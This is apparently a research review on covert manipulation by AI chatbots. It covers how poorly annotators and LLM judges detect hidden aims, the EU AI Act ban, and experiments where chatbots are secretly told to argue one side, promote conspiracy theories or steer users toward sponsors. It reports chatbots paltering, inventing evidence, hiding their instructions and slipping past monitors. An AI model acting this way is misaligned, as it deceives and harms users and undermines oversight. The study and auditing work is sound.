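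Labels are easier to assign when they describe something visible. Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, classify product recommendations in 630 simulated conversations by whether the user asked for one, which an annotator can check in the transcript without guessing at motives. However, this kind of label is less closely connected to hidden intentions. If a parent asks where to buy a uniform and the chatbot recommends its sponsor's shop, the recommendation counts as solicited even if the sponsorship influenced it. An honest chatbot may also suggest a useful product without being asked.

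### How well people agree on the labels

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* aimed to warn users about manipulative tactics during a conversation, which required identifying tactics and incentives from the text alone. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 chatbot replies, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.352 to 0.486. An LLM classifier's agreement with them was 0.010 to 0.106, hardly better than chance. The researchers dropped the classifier and instead took the labels from the chatbot's own record of the tactic it had planned for each reply.

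Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, report much higher agreement, 0.835, for comments that undisclosed AI accounts had posted on Reddit. They labelled eight cognitive biases, such as generalising from a few anecdotes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports agreement of at least 0.91 on how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye.

| Study | What people judged | Sample | Agreement |
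|---|---|---|---|
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Tactics and incentives | 100 replies | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Shen and colleagues | Which tactic a reply uses | 98 replies | 0.47 |
| Shen and colleagues | How strongly the chatbot pursues its hidden incentive | 17 conversations | 0.80 |
| Srivastav and colleagues | Whether a given category is present | 40 answers per category | 0.47 to 0.97 |
| Jaidka and Ahmed | Whether a machine's bias label is right | about 400 labels | 0.84 |
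| *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* | Emotional tactics in farewells | 200 replies per app | 0.91 to 1 |

Some of these studies use measures related to kappa that have the same scale. The numbers still aren't directly comparable, because the annotators had very different tasks.

In the Reddit study, a language model assigned the labels and two people checked them. Their first round of comments revealed recurring errors, such as flagging writers who merely described a bias in somebody else's reasoning. Jaidka and Ahmed revised the instructions to exclude such cases, ran the model again, and had it evaluated on the same sample. They acknowledge that the resulting accuracy is an upper bound, since the sample had shaped the revision.

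The checking procedure raises the agreement figure of 0.835 further. Jaidka and Ahmed counted the machine's label as the annotator's own unless the annotator marked it as wrong, in which case they reversed it. Two annotators who approved everything without reading it would therefore have agreed perfectly. The published accuracy and agreement figures imply that one annotator rejected 21 labels and the other 16, and that only two labels were rejected by both. Kappa for the decision to accept or reject a label is about 0.07, so although the annotators accepted most of the machine's labels, they hardly agreed on which ones were wrong. The 0.835 is therefore weak evidence that two people working independently would find the same biases.

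The difficulty of labelling also depends on what is being labelled. Raters can judge from the text whether a comment generalises from an anecdote, but a hidden incentive lies outside the text. Choosing among 17 overlapping tactics is also harder than answering yes or no about one. In the companion-app study, the situation was always the same and the signs were often blunt, such as a reply telling the user they were leaving too soon. The analysis also included only replies on which both raters agreed.

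Training probably also explains part of the gap. When the DISARM team labelled users' replies instead of the chatbot's, three annotators first revised their definitions together on 30 conversations, then reached an agreement of 0.82 on a new sample of 20. Part of that improvement may have come from users' replies being easier to label, because a user who writes "Provide citations." is not concealing anything.

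The two figures from Shen and colleagues suggest that people can agree on where a conversation is heading even when they disagree about the means. The annotators presumably knew which incentive they were rating, which would have made the task easier. The 0.80 is also quite uncertain because it is based on only 17 conversations. Shen and colleagues' LLM judge was less sensitive than the human annotators. On a five-point scale for pursuing a hidden incentive, people gave the chatbots that had one an average of 4.5 and the others 1.4, while the judge gave them 2.2 and 1.2.

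Classifiers of human conversation also have difficulty naming tactics, as the DISARM classifier did. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) tested four ways of prompting a language model to label manipulative dialogue from films. It reports F1 scores of 0.03 to 0.16 for denial, evasion, feigned innocence and rationalisation. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

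### Error rates of LLM judges

Srivastav and colleagues built a test set in which they knew which answers contained a hidden intention, so they didn't have to rely on annotators for the correct labels. The set has 4,000 prompts, 400 for each category, and about half of the answers contain a hidden intention. Three annotators checked a tenth of the answers, and their majority verdict matched the known label in 87.5 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the category.

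The researchers first tried simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples. These worked well on familiar subjects, but when the same kind of intention appeared in a new context, F1 fell below 0.15 for several categories. They also flagged honest answers that shared vocabulary with manipulative ones. For instance, a factual answer about what right-wing extremists think of immigration could look like propaganda.

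LLM judges did better. Srivastav and colleagues tested them with the definition of the category to look for, with all ten definitions, and with only a general request to look for manipulation.

| Judge | Told which category: missed / false alarms | Given all ten: missed / false alarms | Told none: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% / 10% | 9% / 29% | 20% / 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% / 11% | 18% / 21% | 27% / 10% |
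| o3 | 22% / 10% | 33% / 13% | 52% / 3% |

The miss rate is the share of answers with a hidden intention that the judge failed to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean answers, those without a hidden intention, that it flagged. An auditor who suspects undisclosed advertising can use the first condition. An auditor with no particular suspicion has to use one of the others, where every judge missed more hidden intentions, raised more false alarms, or both. Given all ten definitions, GPT-4.1 found slightly more hidden intentions but flagged almost three times as many clean answers. Much of the increase in false alarms came from the political category, where it flagged 88 percent of the clean answers.

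More capable models were not reliably better. When not told which category to look for, GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than the older GPT-4.1 but missed more hidden intentions. Claude Opus 4 had the opposite weakness to o3, missing only 2 percent of the hidden intentions but flagging 66 percent of the clean answers. These results show that general progress had not solved the problem by itself, though stronger models have appeared since and one of them might do better.

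The averages also obscure how rarely the models detected strategic vagueness when they had no category to look for. GPT-4.1 missed 96 percent of these answers, GPT-5.4 missed more than 99 percent and o3 missed all of them. When given the definition, GPT-4.1 missed only 23 percent. This would make sense if a vague answer looks like honest uncertainty until somebody suggests another reading.

Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 missed more cases of commercial manipulation when told to look for them (51 percent) than when told nothing (14 percent). But its false alarm rate was also lower when it was told to look, at 18 percent compared with 27 percent. The specific definition it was given may have made it less likely to flag cases without clear evidence of a commercial motive.

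Some of the false alarms may be correct, because the test set records only one intention per answer and a judge gets no credit for detecting a different, genuine one. However, the intentions were overt and confined to a single reply, and a chatbot that steers the user gently over twenty messages would probably be harder to catch. Srivastav and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of one judge, QwQ-32B, and found that it often used the extra reasoning to justify manipulative answers as benign.

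### Why most alarms would be false

Half of the answers in the test set contain a hidden intention. If the proportion is much lower in everyday use, a judge with the same error rates will be wrong about most of the answers it flags.

Suppose an auditor checks N answers, and let π stand for the *prevalence*, the share that really contain a hidden intention. Then π × N answers contain one and (1 − π) × N do not. The judge finds a share of the first group, its true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly flags a share of the second, its false positive rate (FPR). *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that really contain a hidden intention:

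precision = (TPR × π × N) ÷ (TPR × π × N + FPR × (1 − π) × N)

N appears in every term and cancels:

precision = (TPR × π) ÷ (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

Take 10,000 answers, 100 of them with a hidden intention, and GPT-4.1 with no category to look for. It misses 20 percent of the 100, so it raises 80 true alarms. It also flags 19 percent of the other 9,900, which gives 1,881 false alarms:

precision = 80 ÷ (80 + 1,881) = about 4 percent

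A flag multiplies the initial odds of 1 to 99 by 0.80 ÷ 0.19, or about 4.2, which raises them only to about 4.2 to 99.

| Prevalence | Precision of the same judge |
|---|---|
| 50% | 81% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |

At a prevalence of 1 percent, an auditor would have to read about 25 flagged answers to find one real case. The auditor's own judgement of those answers would also be unreliable, given how little the DISARM annotators agreed. Telling GPT-4.1 which category to look for raises precision only to about 8 percent. Precision reaches about 14 percent with o3, which flags answers more sparingly but misses more than half of the cases. A judge that finds 80 percent of the cases could wrongly flag only 0.8 percent of the clean answers if half of its flags are to be correct.

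If two judges had GPT-4.1's error rates and made independent mistakes, counting only the answers that both flag would raise precision to 15 percent, with 64 true alarms and about 357 false ones. Many of the same answers are likely to mislead both language models, so the actual gain would be smaller.

The 1 percent prevalence is only an illustration. Srivastav and colleagues argue that most of their categories plausibly occur at low rates in ordinary use, but nobody has measured these rates well. In some settings the rate is much higher. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found at least one manipulative tactic in 37.4 percent of farewell replies from five apps. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. A sixth app, Flourish, produced none. At a prevalence of 37.4 percent, the judge in the example would have a precision of 72 percent. An imperfect judge is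 therefore much more useful if auditors first find the products and situations in which a hidden aim is likely.

### Auditing many answers together

An auditor may be able to detect a chatbot's hidden aim by showing that its answers change systematically under some condition, without knowing which answers are manipulative. The judge's individual errors matter less in such a comparison because they occur both with and without the condition. Srivastav and colleagues leave such audits to future work, but their error rates allow a rough calculation.

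For a judge that finds 80 percent of cases and wrongly flags 19 percent of the rest:

share flagged = 0.80 × π + 0.19 × (1 − π)

The judge flags 19 percent of answers when none contains a hidden intention, and about 22 percent when 5 percent do. If an auditor compared 10,000 answers from an old version of a chatbot with 10,000 from a new one, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.6 percentage points. The auditor could therefore detect the three-point difference, even though most of the flagged answers would still be false alarms. A change from zero to 1 percent would be hard to distinguish from chance, because it raises the flagged share by only 0.6 points. The auditor would need more than 30,000 answers from each version before that gap was twice the usual chance variation.

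There is some evidence that summary figures are more stable than individual labels. In DarkBench, human annotators and the three LLM judges agreed only moderately on brand bias (kappa of 0.44 to 0.49) and sneaking (0.42 to 0.56), but Kran and colleagues report that the summary figures for models and patterns were consistent across judges.

Pooling does not remove errors that all point in the same direction. The Gemini judge rated brand bias in Gemini models more leniently than the other two judges did, and a larger sample would not have corrected this. The calculation also assumes that the false alarm rate stays the same. If the new version writes more emphatically and the judge's false alarm rate rises from 19 to 22 percent as a result, the increase looks the same as one caused by hidden intentions. More answers also won't help where the judge can hardly tell the two kinds of answer apart.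 When o3 was not given a category to look for, it flagged none of the strategically vague answers, so its totals would not reveal any increase in them.

A better audit would change only the suspected cause and count a visible result. An auditor who suspects the uniform manufacturer could put the same thousand questions to the sponsored chatbot and to the same model without the operator's instructions. If the first recommends the manufacturer's shop in 40 percent of its answers and the second in 5 percent, nobody needs to judge the intention behind any single reply. But the auditor needs access to both versions and has to ask the right questions while posing as the right kind of user. Srivastav and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model usually answered appropriately but subtly steered users who seemed vulnerable. An auditor who looked only at the average over all users could easily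 miss this.

Even a clear result would not show whether the operator wrote an instruction or gave the chatbot the manufacturer's brochures without thinking about the effect. With Grok, only a statement from xAI confirmed that an instruction existed.

### What the EU's ban requires

Srivastav and colleagues describe the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, as prohibiting systems that covertly manipulate or steer users. They conclude that the ban is hard to enforce as long as auditors cannot reliably detect such behaviour. The prohibition in Article 5(1)(a) is narrower than this description, and detection is only part of what an authority has to prove. The article forbids companies to sell, supply or use an AI system when the following conditions hold:

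- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

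In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says an authority must establish all of the conditions. The phrase "objective or effect" makes this somewhat easier, because an authority that can show the effect does not also have to show that anyone intended it. According to the Act's recitals, the company need not have intended significant harm either.

A label from an annotator or an LLM judge is mainly evidence about the first condition, the technique, and a single label is weak evidence even for that. A pooled audit gives better evidence that the technique is systematic rather than accidental. The other conditions concern effects on people. Shen and colleagues found that most existing detectors of manipulative language had almost no correlation with how much users' beliefs changed, so flagging a text does not show that it had an effect. Showing that a person would have decided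 differently requires a randomised comparison or evidence about that particular person.

Authorities may also be able to obtain the system prompt and the company's internal documents. These would help most in detecting aims that somebody wrote down, and much less in detecting a tendency that arose in training.

The harm condition in Article 5 probably excludes many of the hidden intentions in the ten categories. A cooking assistant that promotes a sponsor's appliance or a chatbot that praises uniforms on a manufacturer's behalf may mislead users, but the likely loss is only the price of the product. Advertising and consumer protection laws may cover such cases. Article 5 is more likely to apply to a chatbot that covertly steers people into ruinous investments or away from medical treatment.

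## Experiments on one-sided answers

Researchers can compare a one-sided chatbot with a balanced one, with one slanted the other way, or with no conversation. Comparing it with a balanced chatbot comes closest to isolating the effect of one-sidedness, because both groups discuss the same subject with a chatbot. Comparing two opposite slants shows how far apart chatbots can move people's beliefs, but not whether one slant or both caused the difference. Comparing it with no conversation measures the effect of the whole conversation, including any facts that a balanced chatbot would also have supplied.

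In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 Americans to rate, on a scale from 1 to 8, whether the United States should spend more or less on defence. Participants answered the question again after talking to a chatbot that argued for higher spending, argued for lower spending or stayed neutral.

| Comparison | Effect of the chatbot that argued for higher spending |
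|---|---|
| The same people before the conversation | +0.18 points |
| People who talked to the neutral chatbot | +0.43 points |
| People who talked to the chatbot for lower spending | +0.63 points |

The first figure is the smallest because support for defence spending fell by 0.25 points among people who talked to the neutral chatbot. The chatbot that argued for lower spending reduced support by only 0.19 points more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

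Wise and colleagues wanted to vary only the values the chatbots appealed to, and report that all three gave the same accurate facts. But they also told two of the chatbots to "persuasively convince" the user and told the neutral one not to, so the chatbots also differed in forcefulness. About a third of the 514 people they recruited dropped out or exchanged too few messages to count, which may have made the groups less alike. Other experiments on one-sided answers have also varied more than which considerations the answers included.

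### Opinionated help with writing and searching

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on a writing assistant rather than a chatbot. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, based on the model GPT-3, that suggested how their text might continue. The researchers added a hidden instruction that made the suggestions favour social media for one group and criticise it for the other. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, request another or keep typing.

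People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the unaided group. The favourable assistant shifted answers to this question by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the opposite direction, so the two assisted groups were about 0.4 standard deviations apart.

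Laziness explains only part of the effect on the posts. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without help from the assistant and took only 11.5 percent entirely from its suggestions. The slant was strongest in posts finished quickly, but it was still clear among participants who spent four to six minutes on the task.

No group had a balanced assistant. The two slanted assistants moved opinions in opposite directions, so merely having an assistant can't explain both effects. It's less clear whether the content of the arguments explains them. The slant appeared in participants' first sentences and stayed about the same throughout, whereas one would expect persuasion by argument to build up gradually. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people without firm opinions may partly infer what they think from what they have just written. If so, the result may not apply to people who only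 read a chatbot's answer.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026. In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, participants' attitudes again moved towards the side that the suggestions favoured. The issues included standardised testing in education, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, attitudes shifted by about half a point on a five-point scale, warnings did not noticeably reduce the effect, and people who did not accept the suggested text also moved. This last result suggests that reading the suggestions may be enough to shift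 attitudes, although people who reject suggestions may differ from those who accept them.

A slanted chatbot answer can affect what the user asks next. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had people research universal health care, student debt relief or federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The chatbot based its answers on 47 documents. For some users, the researchers removed the documents that opposed the user's view and told the model to favor that view. For others, they did the reverse. A third group used a neutral version with all the documents.

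The agreeing chatbot had a large effect on what people searched for. Confirmatory queries, in which users look for support for their existing view, made up 43 percent of queries with the agreeing chatbot, 16 percent with the neutral one and 12 percent with the disagreeing one. The effect on attitudes was much smaller. On a six-point scale, users of the agreeing chatbot moved an average of 0.27 points further towards the view they already held, while users of the neutral one did not move on average. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The disagreeing chatbot did not make people's attitudes more moderate, but the essays they wrote afterwards contained fewer arguments for their original view.

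A weakness of the comparisons with the neutral chatbot is that Sharma and colleagues took the 75 people in that group from an earlier experiment and recruited only the other 148 for this one. The difference in queries between the agreeing and disagreeing versions was just as large and does not depend on that group. This difference suggests that a one-sided answer can lead to more one-sided answers, as users ask questions that invite further support for the same view. Researchers who send a chatbot a fixed list of questions would miss this effect.

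### Partisan chatbots and chatbots that disagree

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) assigned each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants could ask the chatbot whatever they liked. In one task, they acted as a city's mayor and divided money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They submitted a first budget, discussed it with the chatbot and submitted a final one.

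Compared with their first budgets, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot gave an average of 5.7 percentage points less of the budget to education and 2.7 less to welfare, and 5.5 more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot added 5.0 points to education and 3.4 to welfare, mostly taken from public safety. The differences from the neutral-chatbot group were clearest in education and veterans' services for these Democrats, and in public safety and education for these Republicans.

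In the other task, participants learned about obscure political subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary marriage. On subjects that conservatives usually support, the two slanted chatbots moved Democrats' opinions in opposite directions. On subjects that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties to the left, and the liberal chatbot had no further effect. Fisher and colleagues suggest that opinions had little room to move further. A comparison with a neutral chatbot can therefore miss a shift that both chatbots cause, so the liberal chatbot's users may still have changed their opinions.

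The researchers also looked for differences in how the chatbots argued about the budget, using a later GPT-4 model to label each conversation. The three versions showed no clear difference in persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values or authority, but they emphasised different aspects of the subject. The conservative chatbot talked more about security, for example, and the liberal one more about fairness. This is some evidence that the choice of considerations mattered more than the style of argument. It isn't conclusive, because the difference in techniques only just failed to reach significance. Also, nearly half of the participants asked for the chatbot's opinion, so they probably received a partisan recommendation along with the selected considerations.

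Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people discuss with a chatbot whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each person's chatbot always disagreed with them, always agreed, or gave one argument for their view and one against it in each reply. Afterwards, 59 percent of those with the disagreeing chatbot had changed their position, compared with 33 percent with the agreeing chatbot and 31 percent with the balanced one.

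With 27 to 29 people in each group, these percentages are very uncertain. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, and it would not have been if 15 people instead of 16 had changed position after talking to the disagreeing chatbot. The study's summary table also lists the difference between the disagreeing and agreeing chatbots as significant, but it was not significant in the test. Song and colleagues counted any move between "agree", "disagree" and "no clear stance" as a change. A third of the people whose chatbot kept agreeing with them made such a move, which suggests that many of these changes have little to do with a chatbot's slant.

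Their counting method may also explain why their results seem opposite to those of Sharma and colleagues, who found an effect for the agreeing chatbot and hardly any for the disagreeing one. A count of changed positions would not include people who already agreed with a statement and became more certain, though the six-point scale could register that change. The disagreeing chatbot in the smaller study also announced its disagreement in every reply, so it was more confrontational than a search tool with missing documents.

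### A favourable account of social media and a balanced one

Velez and colleagues made the comparison that best fits the question in a preliminary test before their eight-week field experiment. In July 2026, they randomly assigned 4,423 registered voters who had joined their chatbot platform to one of two system prompts, and paid them to discuss social media with the chatbot. The prompts applied only when social media came up.

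One prompt told the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health and listed points to use, such as support for isolated people and research that finds little or no average harm. It also told the chatbot not to volunteer any harms and, if the user mentioned one, to acknowledge the point briefly and return to the benefits. The other prompt told the chatbot to give benefits and harms roughly equal weight, stress that the evidence is mixed, and avoid an overall verdict. Both versions could search the web, but the first was told to search for evidence of benefits and the second for evidence on both sides. Both prompts also told the chatbot to keep its instructions secret, so secrecy cannot account for the difference between the groups.

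While the prompts were still active, 2,922 participants answered a survey. Those with the favourable chatbot were 0.168 standard deviations more positive about social media on an index of five questions, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to above about 57 percent of it. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 standard deviations, about 60 percent of the original effect.

The following table shows how much the favourable prompt changed agreement with each statement, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks effects that are unlikely to be due to chance.

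| Statement | During the test | Three weeks later | About nine weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media helps people stay connected | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Too much social media harms young people's mental health | −0.18* | −0.13* | −0.03 |
| Overall, it does more good than harm for mental health | 0.07* | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Children under 16 should be banned from using it | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
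| Scientists agree that it is harmful for mental health | −0.19* | −0.08* | −0.07 |
| All five, scored so that positive means favourable | 0.17* | 0.10* | 0.03 |

Most of the effect was on the two statements about harm. Only the balanced prompt told the chatbot to mention harms, and people who had used the one-sided chatbot were less inclined to believe in them. Both prompts told the chatbot to mention social connection, and agreement that social media helps people stay connected hardly differed between the groups. This pattern would be expected if the effect came mainly from omission. The slant barely changed support for a ban on social media for under-16s.

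The two prompts still differed in more than their selection of points, because the first instructed the chatbot to persuade users and steer them away from objections, while the second instructed it to help them weigh the considerations. The balanced version was also not a neutral baseline for every question. A chatbot that stresses mixed evidence may well reduce people's confidence that scientists agree, so a comparison with people who had not discussed social media might have shown a larger effect on that statement. Velez and colleagues did not preregister this test. However, the sample was large, response rates were similar in both groups, and both groups discussed the same subject with a chatbot. The difference of 0.168 standard deviations is therefore a better estimate of what a favourable slant adds to a conversation than the larger effects from comparisons with no conversation.

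### Arguing for a falsehood with true claims

A slanted chatbot can also invent evidence, and the social media test did not measure how much that would add to its effect. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of selecting evidence from the effect of stating falsehoods. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against the theory, and rated it again. A fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

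The first three experiments used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, standard GPT-4o, and standard GPT-4o instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A second model with web access scored the claims' accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring below 40 as false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory: belief shift / false claims | Arguing against it: belief shift / false claims |
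|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed (1,092 people) | +13.6 points / 26.5% | −12.1 points / 11.8% |
| Standard (814 people) | +11.9 points / 22.8% | −12.9 points / 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate (818 people) | +4.6 points / 5.9% | −11.0 points / 4.0% |

Without the accuracy instruction, the model was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. The instruction reduced the effect of promotion by almost two-thirds and made no clear difference to debunking.

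The reduction had two causes. In about 15 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the accurate model did not do so. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85 percent it did argue for the theory, but with only 64 percent of the standard model's effect. These figures imply that belief rose by about 8 points in those conversations. The accuracy instruction lowered the average effect by about 7 points, of which roughly 4 came from the model making a weaker case and 3 from conversations in which it didn't make the case. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction mainly to the conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory, but by this calculation the weaker case was at least as important.

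The accurate model's remaining effect is the most relevant result for one-sided answers because most claims in those conversations were true. Costello and colleagues describe this as *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot could accurately describe real government cover-ups without mentioning the evidence against the one under discussion. Some claims were still false, but belief rose by 5.1 points even in the most accurate quarter of the third experiment's promoting conversations. The researchers did not assign this level of accuracy at random, and some theories are probably easier to defend with facts than others.

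These experiments had no balanced chatbot and no group without a conversation. Costello and colleagues compared people's ratings before and after the conversation, and justified this by citing earlier research in which people who discussed an unrelated subject hardly changed their beliefs. The effect sizes in standard deviations are also misleading. A rise of 13.6 points is 1.19 standard deviations here because everyone in the sample started out unsure, so their ratings were close together. The same rise would be far fewer standard deviations in a sample that included firm believers and firm sceptics.

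In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 41 percent of its claims were false. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16.1 points with 89 percent false claims, and Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 points with 82 percent. A higher share of false claims evidently didn't guarantee more persuasion, although the models differed in many other ways. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

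Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. With the three models that promoted the theories, the proportion of people willing to post in support of them rose by at most about 9 percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Debunking reduced that proportion by about 24 points. People's private beliefs can change without an equal change in what they are willing to say in public.

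### How the number of claims affects persuasion

If true claims can support a false conclusion, a chatbot that produces many such claims should be especially persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive, with 76,977 people in Britain. The researchers told 19 models to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues, using one of eight strategies. Participants then rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

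The most effective strategy was to present many facts and pieces of evidence. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to appeal to the user's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points. The number of such claims explained an estimated 44 percent of the variation in effects between all the conditions.

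The additional claims were often inaccurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the strategy of presenting facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and a fact-checking model rated 62 percent of them accurate. With other strategies, it made fewer than 10 per conversation, and 78 percent were rated accurate. A typical conversation would therefore have contained more than nine inaccurate claims with the facts strategy and about two with the others.

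The inaccuracies seem to have been a by-product of the large number of claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims made models more persuasive.

This looks inconsistent with the work on conspiracy theories, where an accuracy instruction weakened the model's case even when it kept arguing for the theory. The difference in topics probably explains this. Both sides of a typical political issue have plenty of true evidence, so inventing more adds little to a model's case. A false conspiracy theory has much less true evidence in its favour. Costello and colleagues counted about 12 relevant claims per conversation both with and without the accuracy instruction, so the number of claims cannot explain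 the weaker effect there. How well the claims support the conclusion must matter too.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared people who talked to one-sided models with people who received no arguments on the issue, so the large effects they found do not isolate the effect of one-sidedness. They varied the number of claims only indirectly, through the models' strategies and training, and a strategy that produces more claims may also change other things about a conversation. Across strategies, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the plausible range ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Since the models argued for one side, more claims also generally meant more one-sided claims. To separate the effect of one-sidedness from the effect of the number of claims, researchers could give one group 20 claims for a position and another group 10 claims for it and 10 against, all from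 the same chatbot. If most people resemble the trusting reader in the earlier arithmetic, the first group's views should move much further than the second's.

### How long the effects last and whom they move

Most of these studies measured opinions within minutes of the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the social media test by Velez and colleagues, the combined effect shrank to between 0.06 and 0.08 standard deviations over the following weeks and was no longer distinguishable from zero about nine weeks after the prompts ended. The effect on beliefs about what scientists think lasted longest, with agreement that scientists consider social media harmful still about 0.1 standard deviations lower eight weeks after the first survey. People may forget the arguments in a one-sided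 answer but still remember the impression it gave them of the evidence.

A correction can remove the effect much faster. In the first conspiracy experiment, some participants talked to a chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues then told them that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and focused on false statements. Someone whose chatbot had only left things out would need a correction that supplied the missing considerations.

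Political loyalty did little to prevent persuasion. Fisher and colleagues found that slanted chatbots shifted the views of members of the opposing party. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that their most persuasive combination of methods would shift people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, compared with 15.9 points for participants in general. People who disagree can move further toward the chatbot's position, which probably explains part of this gap.

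Wise and colleagues report a "backfire effect", in which a chatbot that conflicts with a person's values pushes them the other way, but their comparison group gives little support for it. After talking to the chatbot that argued for lower defence spending, 12 of 35 conservatives wanted higher spending than before, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot. Among liberals, 11 percent reduced their preferred spending after talking to the chatbot that argued for an increase, compared with 13 percent after the neutral one. The researchers say that over half of these liberals resisted the chatbot, but most of those people did not change their answer.

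When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, people who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in the direction the model argued, while frequent users of AI and people with more education shifted less. Political identification, religiosity and age did not reliably predict the size of the shift. Fisher and colleagues found some signs of a smaller effect among people who said they knew more about AI than most, but only in a few comparisons. None of these experiments randomly assigned trust, experience or knowledge, so the results don't show that teaching people about AI would make them harder to sway.

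## Experiments on chatbots with a concealed aim

The one-sided chatbots in these experiments usually had instructions that users could not see, so secrecy may account for some of the measured effects. For example, suppose some parents read an answer about school uniforms that a manufacturer secretly sponsored, while others read a balanced answer. Comparing the two groups measures the combined effect of the slant and the secrecy. To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers have to show a third group the same sponsored answer with a note that a manufacturer paid for it. Most experiments on hidden aims have no such group.

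### Everyday advice with a hidden incentive

Shen and colleagues, who compiled the PUPPET list of tactics and incentives, also tested the incentives on 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday request about education or work, money, digital privacy, health or relationships. They then rated a related statement, such as "AI can provide emotional support", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). After exchanging five to ten messages with GPT-4o, which they knew was an AI, they rated the statement again.

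The chatbot had six versions. Four had a hidden incentive, either harmful or prosocial. With a lonely user, a harmful version might present itself as the only place to turn, while a prosocial version might encourage the user to seek out other people. With a shopper, a harmful version would steer towards sponsored products and a prosocial one towards cheaper alternatives. The other two versions were neutral and were instructed to give pros and cons and let the user decide. One harmful, one prosocial and one neutral version also received a profile of the user's personality, values and circumstances, and had to tailor their replies to the profile without mentioning it.

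| Version of the chatbot | Average belief shift towards the incentive |
|---|---|
| Harmful incentive, personalised | +10.4 points |
| Harmful incentive, generic | +9.7 points |
| Prosocial incentive, personalised | −0.4 points |
| Prosocial incentive, generic | −2.8 points |
| Neutral (both versions together) | +1.4 points |

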